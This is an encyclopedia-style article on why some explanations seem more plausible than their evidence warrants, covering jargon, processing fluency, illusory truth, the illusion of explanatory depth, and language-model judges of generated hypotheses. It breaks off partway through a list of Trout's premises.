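# Seductive explanations: the features that make hypotheses seem more plausible than their evidence warrants

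## Surface features, evidential merit and judged plausibility

A seductive explanation is one that people find more plausible than its evidence warrants because of the way it reads. Psychologists have mostly studied such explanations by giving lay people short accounts of scientific findings, some with irrelevant neuroscience, technical vocabulary or extra detail added, and asking for ratings. Philosophers of science have a related worry that scientists may trust a theory because it is elegant or gives them a feeling of insight. The subject now also matters in practice because language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, can write thousands of research hypotheses, and researchers also use the models to score them. In all these settings, somebody judges an idea before anyone has tested it, with little to go on but the text.

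### Substance and surface

A hypothesis is a claim that is still open to test. An explanation is an answer to a question about why or how something happens; *Levels and kinds of explanation*, a paper on neuropsychiatry, calls it a good answer to an "explanation-demanding question". Many hypotheses are tentative explanations. One example is the hypothesis that night-shift nurses make more medication errors because broken sleep reduces working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds). It combines a claim that the nurses make more errors with a claim about why. The evidence for one claim can be much stronger than the evidence for the other, and readers do not always distinguish the two. According to Tešić and Hahn, who study how people weigh explanations from different sources, research has consistently found that giving people an explanation for an event raises their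 confidence in the event itself.

The substance of a hypothesis consists of its variables (shift, sleep, working memory, errors), its mechanism, its predictions and the evidence behind it. A surface feature is any property of the presentation that can change while the substance stays fixed, such as length, word choice, confidence of tone or the author's name. O'Keefe, a communication researcher, argues that persuasion studies should define such features by intrinsic properties of the message and never by their effects. The same advice applies here, because if "seductive wording" meant wording that raises ratings, the finding that seductive wording raises ratings would be true by definition.

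Surface and substance are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because rewording a hypothesis can change what it claims. Replacing "broken sleep" with "fragmented REM sleep" makes the wording more technical, but it also adds a claim about which stage of sleep matters.

Evidential merit is how strongly the available evidence and background knowledge support a hypothesis. The hypothesis about the nurses has middling merit. *The relationship between shift work, circadian rhythms, and cognitive function*, a study of intensive-care nurses, cites an estimate that errors are about 30% more frequent among night staff than day staff. *Individual Circadian Preference, Shift Work, and Risk of Medication Errors*, a survey of Italian midwives, cites a finding that the quality of nurses' sleep just before a 12-hour shift predicted errors better than the quantity did. But the same passage lists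 understaffing, workload and haste as the most commonly named causes of errors, any of which could differ between day and night. The sleep research in that passage also concerns attention and reaction time, so the working-memory step in the hypothesis has the least support.

A plausibility rating is an evaluator's judgment of how likely a hypothesis is to be true, made before the hypothesis is tested. Inflation is how much a feature raises that rating when the feature adds nothing to the hypothesis's evidential merit.

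### Five things that a rating can measure

Researchers in this area often ask participants one of several related questions instead of asking them to rate plausibility, and readers then treat the answers as interchangeable.

| Measure | A question that would elicit it |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfying is this explanation of the nurses' errors? |
| Sense of understanding | Do you feel that you now grasp why the errors happen? |
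| Convincingness | How persuasive is the case for it? |
| Probability of truth | How likely is it that broken sleep causes the extra errors by reducing working memory? |
| Worth pursuing | Should somebody spend time and money on testing it? |

How satisfying an explanation is does not reliably indicate whether it is true. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, give the example of a football team that lost "because they scored fewer points", which is accurate but unsatisfying. Just-so stories, by contrast, are satisfying but false. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although both scientists and lay people use it as a cue and it drives their judgments of plausibility.

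Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying even when it makes it harder to follow. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) had 737 people rate circular explanations, such as that crushed candy gives off light because candy is crushed. Adding technical terms raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on the rating scale and left comprehensibility roughly unchanged. Replacing plain terms with technical ones raised satisfaction by 0.40 points and lowered comprehensibility by 0.48. Measuring only one of these ratings would therefore miss part of jargon's effect.

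People can call an argument persuasive without changing their minds. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found a real but loose correlation of 0.41, after correction for measurement error, between how effective people judged messages to be and the attitudes the messages were meant to shift. People also often prefer simpler explanations by more than the probabilities justify, but *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found no such bias when participants estimated how probable the explanations were before any evidence. Those estimates leaned towards complex explanations because participants made mistakes in arithmetic.

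The softer measures are still relevant to belief. In the mock-jury studies of *The Message or the Messenger*, an expert witness gave either a more or a less satisfying explanation for the same conclusion. Jurors who heard the more satisfying one thought the witness had more expertise, and that impression predicted verdicts in line with the testimony. So satisfaction can influence decisions, but how much it does so is an empirical question that a study measuring only satisfaction does not settle.

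Whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing is the measure that differs most from the others, and it is often the one people need for machine-generated hypotheses. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. As Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise*, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, which a scientist can reasonably do even if the theory is less credible than its rivals. Fischer's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Much of the research at the time favoured the acid theory, so the idea was not yet acceptable, but it opened a great deal of work. Conversely, David Hilbert's contribution to the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, solved its problem and closed a research programme.

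*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) quotes a reading of Charles Sanders Peirce on which priority should go to hypotheses whose tests would be easy, interesting and informative. The same paper objects that a hypothesis may meet these conditions unevenly, so the rule alone leaves many choices open. The rule still shows why an improbable hypothesis can deserve high priority. A hypothesis with a one-in-twenty chance of being true and an easy, decisive test may be worth pursuing before one with a one-in-two chance that needs a ten-year trial. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) adds that judgments about whether to pursue a hypothesis do not compete with judgments about whether it is true, because researchers make them at different stages.

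Fischer reports Heather Douglas's view that scope, simplicity and potential explanatory power are reasons to pursue a theory, whereas fit with the data and consistency bear more on accepting it. If that is right, a higher score for the simpler version of an idea, when raters are asked only "how good is this idea?", does not show that they made a mistake. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate model-written hypotheses separately on novelty, feasibility, probability of truth and willingness to adopt. Scientists tended to rate hypotheses that resembled their own ideas as more probable but less novel, which a single overall score would have hidden.

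### The fixed-substance experiment

The basic experiment is simple to describe. Write the nurse hypothesis twice, so that both versions make the same claim. Change one surface feature. Assign the versions to raters at random, and compare the average ratings. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, whose SciStyleBench benchmark runs this test on language models, write an idea as a pair ⟨S, T⟩ of substance and style. In slightly simplified notation, the quantity of interest is

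Δ = J(S, T′) − J(S, T),

where J is the judge's score and T′ is the altered style. A judge who responds only to substance gives a Δ close to zero.

A study that collected a few hundred existing hypotheses instead of rewriting them would probably find that the well-written ones scored higher, but it couldn't show that the writing was the reason. People who write carefully may also read the literature carefully and propose better ideas, so raters could be responding to the ideas alone. Assigning raters to texts at random doesn't solve this, because the better-written texts may still contain the better ideas. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) makes the point formally by dividing a text into the attribute under study and everything else. The *natural* effect of the attribute includes the effect of whatever wording usually accompanies it. The *isolated* effect is its effect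 when all the other wording has the same distribution with and without the attribute.

Rewriting a text to test the effect of one feature can mislead, because rewriters seldom change only that feature. *RATE* (2024) demonstrates this with a reward model, a program that developers train on human preferences to score texts. It tested a deliberately trivial attribute, whether a text starts with a vowel. One text that did so, and also contained typos, scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to start with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6, but the rewriter had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference. Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite subjects both texts to the same incidental changes. Across a variety of reward models and datasets, the estimates from this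 method differed substantially from the naive estimates.

Most ways of adding a feature also add words, so length can confound the comparison. Cruz and Lombrozo addressed this by running one version with added jargon and another in which jargon replaced other text without changing the length. It also helps to vary quality alongside style, because a judge who gives every hypothesis the same score would show no effect of style but would also fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes neuroscience experiments that varied both, crossing good and circular explanations with the presence or absence of irrelevant brain language. Even with these controls, the added text may really have improved the explanation. Asking experts to confirm that it explains nothing reduces this concern,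 but relies on the experts being right.

### How large is an effect?

An effect size measures how big a difference is. It is distinct from statistical significance, because with enough raters even a trivial difference will pass a significance test. The simplest effect size is the raw gap in points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide this gap by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual ratings, and call the result *d*. In the circular-explanation study, the variances that Cruz and Lombrozo report imply a standard deviation of about 1.85 points, so the 0.68-point gain from added jargon gives a *d* of roughly 0.37. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the jargon version would be higher than one of the plain version about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if jargon had no effect.

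Other studies report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) gathered existing meta-analyses of persuasive wording and structure. The average effect in a typical meta-analysis was an *r* of about 0.10, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. The range in which they would expect a new study's result to fall included both negative and positive values, so the choice that works better on average can easily do worse in a given case. Persuasiveness is different from plausibility, but these results are a reason to doubt that wording has a large, reliable effect.

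When a judge keeps only the top few of several hundred nearly equal hypotheses, even a shift of a fraction of a point can determine whether one is selected. Ji and colleagues found that changes in style alone moved ideas into and out of the selected group.

### When a feature is evidence

Suppose that a clean experiment shows that fluent prose raises ratings of probability. Is that a mistake? It depends on whether fluent prose is more common among true hypotheses than among false ones, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the test:

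posterior odds = prior odds × P(feature if true) / P(feature if false).

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Here, *cue validity* means how well the feature separates true from false hypotheses in that body of text, and it is higher the further the likelihood ratio is from 1.

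If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2 and a feature is equally common in true and false hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 0.25 and the probability at 0.2, so any rise in the rating is inflation. If the feature instead appears in 60% of true hypotheses and 40% of false ones, the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 0.375, and the probability rises to 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.27. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 200 are true and 120 of those have the feature, while 800 are false and 320 of those have it, so 120 of the 440 with the feature are true. A reader who goes from 0.2 to 0.27 on noticing the feature has reasoned well, but going to 0.5 gives far too much weight to a real but weak clue.

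The relevant ratio is the one among hypotheses that are alike in everything else the reader has taken into account. Suppose fluent writing goes with truth only because fluent writers cite better evidence. Someone who skims can then fairly use fluency as a stand-in for the evidence, but someone who has read and weighed the evidence learns nothing more from the fluency, and would be counting the evidence twice by giving the hypothesis extra credit for it.

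The same problem limits what the fixed-substance experiment can prove. An experimenter who adds a feature by coin toss forces its ratio to 1 within the experiment, so any resulting rise in ratings must be inflation. But the raters may be applying a habit that serves them fairly well on ordinary texts. Showing that the habit itself is an error also requires knowing how often the feature appears among true and false hypotheses in the material raters normally encounter. Experiments on ratings lack these frequencies because they do not track which hypotheses turned out to be true.

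### Generators and model judges

A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation at each step. A user can have it propose hypotheses by giving it a research question and some background. Bao and colleagues did this with recent preprints. One model extracted each paper's central puzzle, surrounding facts and hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and facts alone. Nothing in this procedure requires the output to be true. Repeating it takes little effort, whereas experiments and expert reading take a lot, so developers filter the hypotheses before experts read or test them.

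The filter is often a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks hypotheses. The user usually either gives it a hypothesis, a list of criteria and a scale and asks for a score, or shows it two hypotheses and asks which is better. Developers can also train a judge on human ratings, which makes it a reward model. Some scoring methods don't need a written verdict. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports better rankings from logits, the raw numbers a model uses to choose its next word, than from prompted judges.

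The 60-to-40 split in the previous section might hold for hypotheses that people wrote, if polish took effort and people put that effort into ideas they had already checked. But a generator can polish all 1,000 hypotheses equally, the 200 true ones and the 800 false ones. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1, and the probability that a polished hypothesis is true returns to 0.2. A person or model that learned its habits from the older, human-written text would presumably still judge polished hypotheses more plausible.

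## Ease of reading and judged truth

A sentence is easier to read when it is well written, set in clear type or already familiar. Psychologists call the feeling of ease that comes with reading, perceiving or recalling something *processing fluency*, and many experiments suggest that people take it as a sign of truth. But ease isn't always an advantage, since difficult prose can also impress readers. Schwarz (2018) argues that the feeling of ease also contributes to judgments of beauty.

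The *fluency heuristic*, in the strict sense, is a rule for judging which of two things has the higher value on some quantity, such as which of two cities has more people. As Schwikert and Curran (2014) state the rule, a person who recognizes both should infer that the one they retrieve faster from memory has the higher value. The rule can work because people hear more often about large cities than about small ones. In four experiments, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, found that retrieval speed could indicate real-world quantities and that people could tell which of two names came to them faster. People's answers tended to follow the rule, especially when they answered quickly.

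The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has seen or heard it before. It involves no comparison of quantities, and evidence that retrieval speed tracks city size is not evidence that easy-to-read sentences are true.

### From ease to belief

In the standard experiment on illusory truth, published in 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had participants listen to forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, and rate each from 1, definitely false, to 7, definitely true. In a later session they heard twenty of these again and twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true.

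The usual explanation has four steps. An earlier encounter with a statement makes it easier to process. The person notices the ease, but not necessarily its source. They attribute the ease to the statement itself and conclude that the statement is probably true.

The effect also appears for statements that people don't recognize, according to Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, so it can't come only from remembering the first encounter and counting it as a second source that agrees. They also describe an experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues in which participants heard some statements from a man and some from a woman, and learned that everything one of the two said was false. Participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than new ones, apparently because the statements were still easy to process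 after participants had forgotten who said them.

Psychologists disagree about the third step. On one view, as Garcia-Marques and colleagues explain, people mistake familiarity for truth, so they may stop doing so once they realize why the statement feels familiar. On the other view, people have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, and they judge accordingly, without mistaking the source of the ease.

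Christian Unkelbach tested the second view in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) by teaching people to associate ease of reading with falsehood. Participants in one condition first saw statements they knew to be true or false, with all the false ones in easy-to-read colours and all the true ones in hard-to-read colours. When they then judged unfamiliar statements, they called the hard-to-read ones true more often. A fixed link between ease and belief can't explain this reversal, which also extended to repetition. Participants who had learned to distrust easy-to-read statements also distrusted statements they had seen before.

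The referential theory puts less weight on the feeling of ease. It holds that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions, and that people judge a statement true when those connections are numerous and consistent. If so, repetition should do little to make a claim seem true when it conflicts with what a person already knows.

### Colour, rhyme and photographs

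Repetition changes what people remember as well as how easily they read, so researchers have looked for ways to vary ease alone. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) did this with colour. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which did not. Participants judged the less visible statements true about half the time, and the highly visible ones more often.

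More recent work casts doubt on this result. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) reported two online experiments that found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier. After pooling their results with those of the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

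In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that participants judged aphorisms more accurate in rhyming form than in non-rhyming form. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of "Birds of a feather flock together" against "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". This pair also shows how hard it is to change one feature at a time, because the rhyming version is a well-known proverb and "conjointly" is a clumsy word.

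With photographs, too, it can be unclear exactly what the experimenter has changed. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed people the names of celebrities and asked for a quick "true" or "false". One group judged the claim that each person was alive, and another that each was dead. Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which didn't show whether the person was still alive. When the name was unfamiliar, the photograph made people more likely to answer "true", whichever claim they were judging. If they had simply taken the photograph as a sign of life, it would have made them less likely to believe that the person was dead.

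Short verbal descriptions had much the same effect as the photographs. In its summary of the work, the British Psychological Society quotes the researchers' speculation that both help people generate "pseudo evidence" for the claim. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) think the best-supported explanation is that a picture makes its subject easier to think about. A picture of a thermometer makes it easier to think about thermometers, and so to accept the false claim that the liquid metal inside one is magnesium. These explanations may overlap, since a person who can easily picture something can probably also think of reasons to believe claims about it. A vivid paragraph about life on a night ward might likewise make the hypothesis about nurses' errors seem more plausible.

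*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that photos that provide no evidence for a claim can make it seem truer, and that this effect lasts beyond the initial snap judgment. Predictions are closer to untested hypotheses than trivia claims are, and for these *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future* (2018) describes a narrower bias towards favourable outcomes.

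### How much repetition matters, and to whom

There is much more evidence for the effect of repetition than for that of colour or rhyme. In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 51 studies. They estimated the effect at a *d* of 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and at about 0.5 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Cruz and Lombrozo found a gain in satisfaction of about the same size when they added jargon to circular explanations.

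The effect varied widely around this average. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for trivia and similar statements, but 0.17 for news headlines. The effect depended more on what people did when they first encountered the statements. It was above 0.4 if they read passively or did an unrelated task, but only 0.10, with an uncertainty range that included zero, if they had to judge whether each statement was true. Warning people that some of the statements might be false made no detectable difference.

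Psychologists long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported that it also worked on statements whose truth or falsity participants knew. They compared two accounts of what happens when knowledge and ease conflict. Let *K* be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that they go by ease, and *G* the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither. If ease comes first, the probability of calling a false statement true is

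F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

If knowledge comes first, it is

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

The difference matters most for well-known facts. Suppose *K* is 0.9 and *G* is 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.2. If ease takes precedence over knowledge, the probability of believing a falsehood rises from 14.5% to 24%. If knowledge takes precedence, it rises from 5.5% to 6%.

Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the account in which ease comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. After correcting a technical flaw in the knowledge-first model, the researchers found that they couldn't distinguish between the two models using earlier data, so they ran an experiment that could. In it, 198 people rated how interesting they found 60 statements, then judged 120 statements, including those 60, as true or false. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true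 statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on implausible false ones. The knowledge-first model fitted this pattern well, while the ease-first model fitted it badly.

In their second experiment, some statements came after a helpful hint. For example, people read "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. The hints made people much more accurate but didn't shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit better, though this time it also differed significantly from the data. So knowledge seems to weaken the effect without reliably removing it. Nobody yet knows whether an untested hypothesis is true, so an expert's protection depends on knowing related facts that make it implausible.

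### Mixed lists and batches

Ease of reading may influence judgments more when it is unexpected. In an experiment by Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams, people read real words, invented words that were easy to pronounce, such as HENSION, and invented words that were hard to pronounce, such as STOFWUS. They read the real words most easily, but they most often wrongly remembered having seen words like HENSION before. People expect real words to be easy to read, but when a meaningless word is surprisingly easy, they seem to take the ease as a sign that they have seen it before.

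The same reasoning predicts a larger truth effect when a list mixes easy and hard items, because each easy item stands out against its neighbours. If every item is easy, the reader comes to expect ease and has no reason to explain it. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, review the case for treating fluency as relative in this way, and Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, found that the effect of repetition depended on the make-up of the list. In the clearest demonstration, Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that related photographs made claims seem truer when each person saw some claims with photographs and some without, but not when separate groups saw only one kind.

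Other results fit less well. Aktepe and Heck followed runs of hard-to-read statements with an easy one, and this had no effect on judged truth either. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at 0.38 when the same people judged both repeated and new statements, and at 0.17 when different people judged each kind. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the lower figure rests on five estimates and is compatible with anything from −0.28 to 0.61.

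If ease of reading is relative, a hypothesis will score higher in a batch of clumsily written ones than in a batch of polished ones. A laboratory that splits 500 hypotheses among ten raters and takes the fifty highest scores would then select some hypotheses partly because the others in their batch were badly written. The problem would be worst where researchers' rough notes are mixed with a language model's finished paragraphs, because differences in ease would then correspond to who wrote each hypothesis.

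Batches can also contain several versions of one idea. Ye and colleagues found that restating the gist of a claim raised its judged truth, as exact repetition did, so a later version might seem truer because raters have already seen the earlier ones. Based on the 0.10 figure, the effect should be smaller for raters who judge the truth of each hypothesis as they read it, although this benefit seems to fade after about two days.

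### Is ease a reasonable clue?

Reber and Unkelbach argue that judging truth by ease of processing, or fluency, is reasonable in ordinary life, even though it counts as a bias in experiments where repetition is independent of truth. They adopt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough, which they take to mean more often than chance. They consider only statements a person has already encountered, and assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and Bayes' theorem gives P(true | fluent) = P(true). So if more than half of the statements a person has encountered are true, a fluent one is more likely true than false. Suppose that 90% are true and that people call 60% of fluent statements "true", about the rate in an experiment with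 71 students. They will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

The algebra supports less than it seems to, because a ratio of 1 means that ease doesn't help distinguish true familiar statements from false ones. Someone who believed every familiar statement would be right 90% of the time without considering ease.

Fluency is informative about truth when it separates statements that people have met before from the many that nobody repeats. Reber and Unkelbach give a reviewer's example in a footnote. Suppose that one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true statements are fluent but only one in a thousand of the false ones is. Learning that a statement is fluent then raises the probability that it is true from 0.1% to about 25%. This makes fluency a very strong clue, but someone who believed every fluent statement would still be wrong about three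 times out of four. A cue can therefore be informative without being right more than half the time, and the reverse is also possible.

The defence therefore depends on the claim that most statements people come across are true. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has measured this directly, but they give reasons to believe it. There is one true figure for the height of the Cheops pyramid and countless false ones, so the true figure should come up more often than any single false one. Speakers mostly say what they believe, and a check of cancer information on Wikipedia and a professional database found errors in under 2% of cases. True statements also have to be consistent with one another, and people process related words more easily than unrelated ones.

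These are decent reasons to think that familiar facts in an encyclopedia are true, but they are weaker for topics where people repeat claims because they are interesting. In an older study that the same paper cites, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but people heard far more about homicide.

The main premise doesn't hold for untested hypotheses. If 20% of them are true and readers call 60% of the fluent ones "true", the same formula gives an accuracy of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The point about honest speakers doesn't help either, because people can propose a hypothesis without believing it.

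The other reasons for treating ease of reading as a sign of truth also fail when a generator writes true and false claims equally well. The pyramid argument depends on people looking up the height and repeating the correct figure. A generator can produce a hundred rival mechanisms for the nurses' errors, stating each once and in equally easy prose, so neither repetition nor ease of reading helps identify the right one. Consistency doesn't help much either, since each mechanism can be internally consistent.

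A generated hypothesis that is easy to read because it resembles findings repeated in the literature might be somewhat more likely to be true, since some of those findings will have survived testing. But Reber and Unkelbach noted that the link between resemblance and truth still needed study, and that people seem unable to tell one source of ease from another. A reader who finds a hypothesis more plausible because it resembles earlier findings will therefore also tend to find it more plausible when it is well typeset.

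Readers could in principle learn to discount ease of reading, as Unkelbach's participants did in a single session, but those participants knew which of the training statements were true. In the experiments that Ye and colleagues pooled, participants mostly didn't know this, and the proportion of true statements made no difference to the effect. People who rate research hypotheses have similarly little feedback, because the results that would correct them may take years to arrive.

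## The feeling of understanding an explanation

Explanations can produce a *sense of understanding*, the feeling of having grasped why something happens. This feeling is different from ease of reading, since a sentence such as "Osorno is in Chile" can be easy to read without seeming to explain anything. People often have the feeling about mechanisms they cannot describe, and philosophers disagree about how far to trust it.

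### Rating a zipper twice

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood things like zippers and can openers, then had them try to explain some of them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the stages:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
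2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
3. For four of the items, they wrote out the mechanism as a chain of causes, step by step.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The ratings fell, and a later calculation from two of the original studies put the effect at *d* = 0.49. People believe they can explain a mechanism in more detail than they can, which Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Warning participants about the test made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the blog Skeptophilia.

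Tests of what people know also suggest that the first ratings were too high, which the lower second ratings alone do not prove. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

People judge other kinds of knowledge more accurately. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) point out in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the original experiments found no illusion for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and a much smaller one for facts and stories. One likely reason is that facts are easy to check. Someone unsure whether they know the capital of Peru can try to recall it, and a name either comes to mind or doesn't. A mechanism has no such obvious end point, because each step has a further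 mechanism underneath it. Keil's explanation is that people have rough theories of how kinds of things work, and mistake recognizing the general pattern for being able to give the details.

Social pressure may also contribute. Gaviria and Corredor earlier found larger illusions of understanding for topics that people think they ought to understand, but their 2024 experiment with 255 students found no such direct effect.

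### Other reasons for the drop

Some of the drop in ratings may have causes other than people discovering gaps in their understanding. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, so a second rating of the same item will tend to be closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) acknowledges a debate about how much of the illusion this effect accounts for. People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves. Finally, people may interpret the scale differently the second time. They might take "understanding a zipper" to mean knowing roughly how it works until an experimenter asks for every step.

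In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested two of these possibilities. Some participants explained one item, while others copied out a description of a bedroom. Everyone rated the same six items before and after the task. The second experiment used only devices, and the third also included natural phenomena and economic questions.

| What participants rated | Drop in experiment 2 | Drop in experiment 3 |
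|---|---|---|
| The item they had explained | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Items they had not explained | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six items, after copying text | 0.19 | 0.15 |

In the second experiment, about half of the drop occurred even when people explained nothing. Regression to the mean cannot easily account for this half, because nobody had chosen the items for their high first ratings. Without such selection, regression pulls high ratings down and low ratings up, leaving the average unchanged. A general tendency to give lower ratings the second time explains this half better.

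The drop in ratings is also unlikely to be due entirely to participants interpreting the scale differently the second time. Before each rating, Meyers and colleagues told participants to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next, and the ratings still fell.

The middle row of the table is harder to reconcile with the usual account. Explaining a zipper made people less sure that they understood how snow forms, although it can't have shown them any gap in their knowledge of snow. In the third experiment, people's confidence that they understood the item they had explained fell barely further than confidence did after copying. That figure is noisy, since each person explained only one item, and the group sizes suggest that more people dropped out when they had to write an explanation. Still, part of the drop after explaining looks like a general loss of confidence.

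### Knowing what something does

Most people can use a ballpoint pen and know what it is for. When asked how well they understand how a pen works, they may draw on this functional knowledge rather than on what they know about its mechanism. Zemla and Corral tested this by showing 329 students photographs of 41 devices, whole for one group and with the parts exposed for the other. Average ratings of understanding were 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and 40 of the 41 devices were rated higher when whole. A second experiment replaced the photographs with true-or-false questions. People who had answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than people who had answered questions about functions.

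The photographs may have done more than remind people of mechanisms, since a stapler in six pieces also looks more complicated than a whole one. Confusion with function can't be the only cause of the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The illusion was perhaps slightly smaller in those cases.

Readers of the hypothesis about nurses' errors could have the same confusion. They know that tired people make mistakes, and they can easily confuse this knowledge of what sleep does for people with knowledge of how broken sleep would affect memory.

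### From felt understanding to judged truth

Hypotheses usually leave steps out. The one about the nurses doesn't explain how broken sleep reduces working memory, or how reduced working memory leads to a wrong dose. A reader who feels able to fill in those steps may not check whether the hypothesis includes them, and may then credit it with a complete mechanism that nobody has written down.

Researchers have tested parts of this route, and the experiments above support its starting point, that people overestimate how well they could explain a mechanism. There is also evidence that other people's explanations and demonstrations can produce unearned confidence. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". They also cite a finding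 that people who tend to go with their first intuition reported more understanding of a mechanism after reading a flawed scientific report than more reflective people did. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests a reason: people assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the mechanism underneath.

For explanations to persuade in this way, the feeling of understanding must also make a claim seem truer. Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True*, report that moments of insight can make a claim seem truer even when they are unrelated to it. Evidence from politics is less consistent. If felt understanding strengthens people's opinions, showing them that they can't explain a policy should make their opinions less extreme. One well-known experiment found this, but according to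 Humiston's *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, the result has not replicated consistently.

The middle link, that the feeling of understanding stops people from checking, is the least tested. Rozenblit and Keil suggested, in a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding*, that the illusion may usefully end searches for deeper understanding that could otherwise go on forever. None of the experiments described here tested this link directly. A direct test would give two groups the same hypothesis with a step missing, raise the sense of understanding in one group, and count how many people in each noticed the gap.

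Even if every link in a causal chain is real, the overall effect may be small. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in each variable raises the next by 0.4 standard deviations. Over three links, the effect is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06 standard deviations.

### Should anyone trust the feeling?

Trout's view, that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to good explanations, rests on roughly three premises:

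1. Biases and ease of processing can produce the feeling in people who have not understood.
2. A feeling that arises in this way is a poor sign that an explanation is correct.
3. Scientists have a better sign, which is whether their models make successful predictions.

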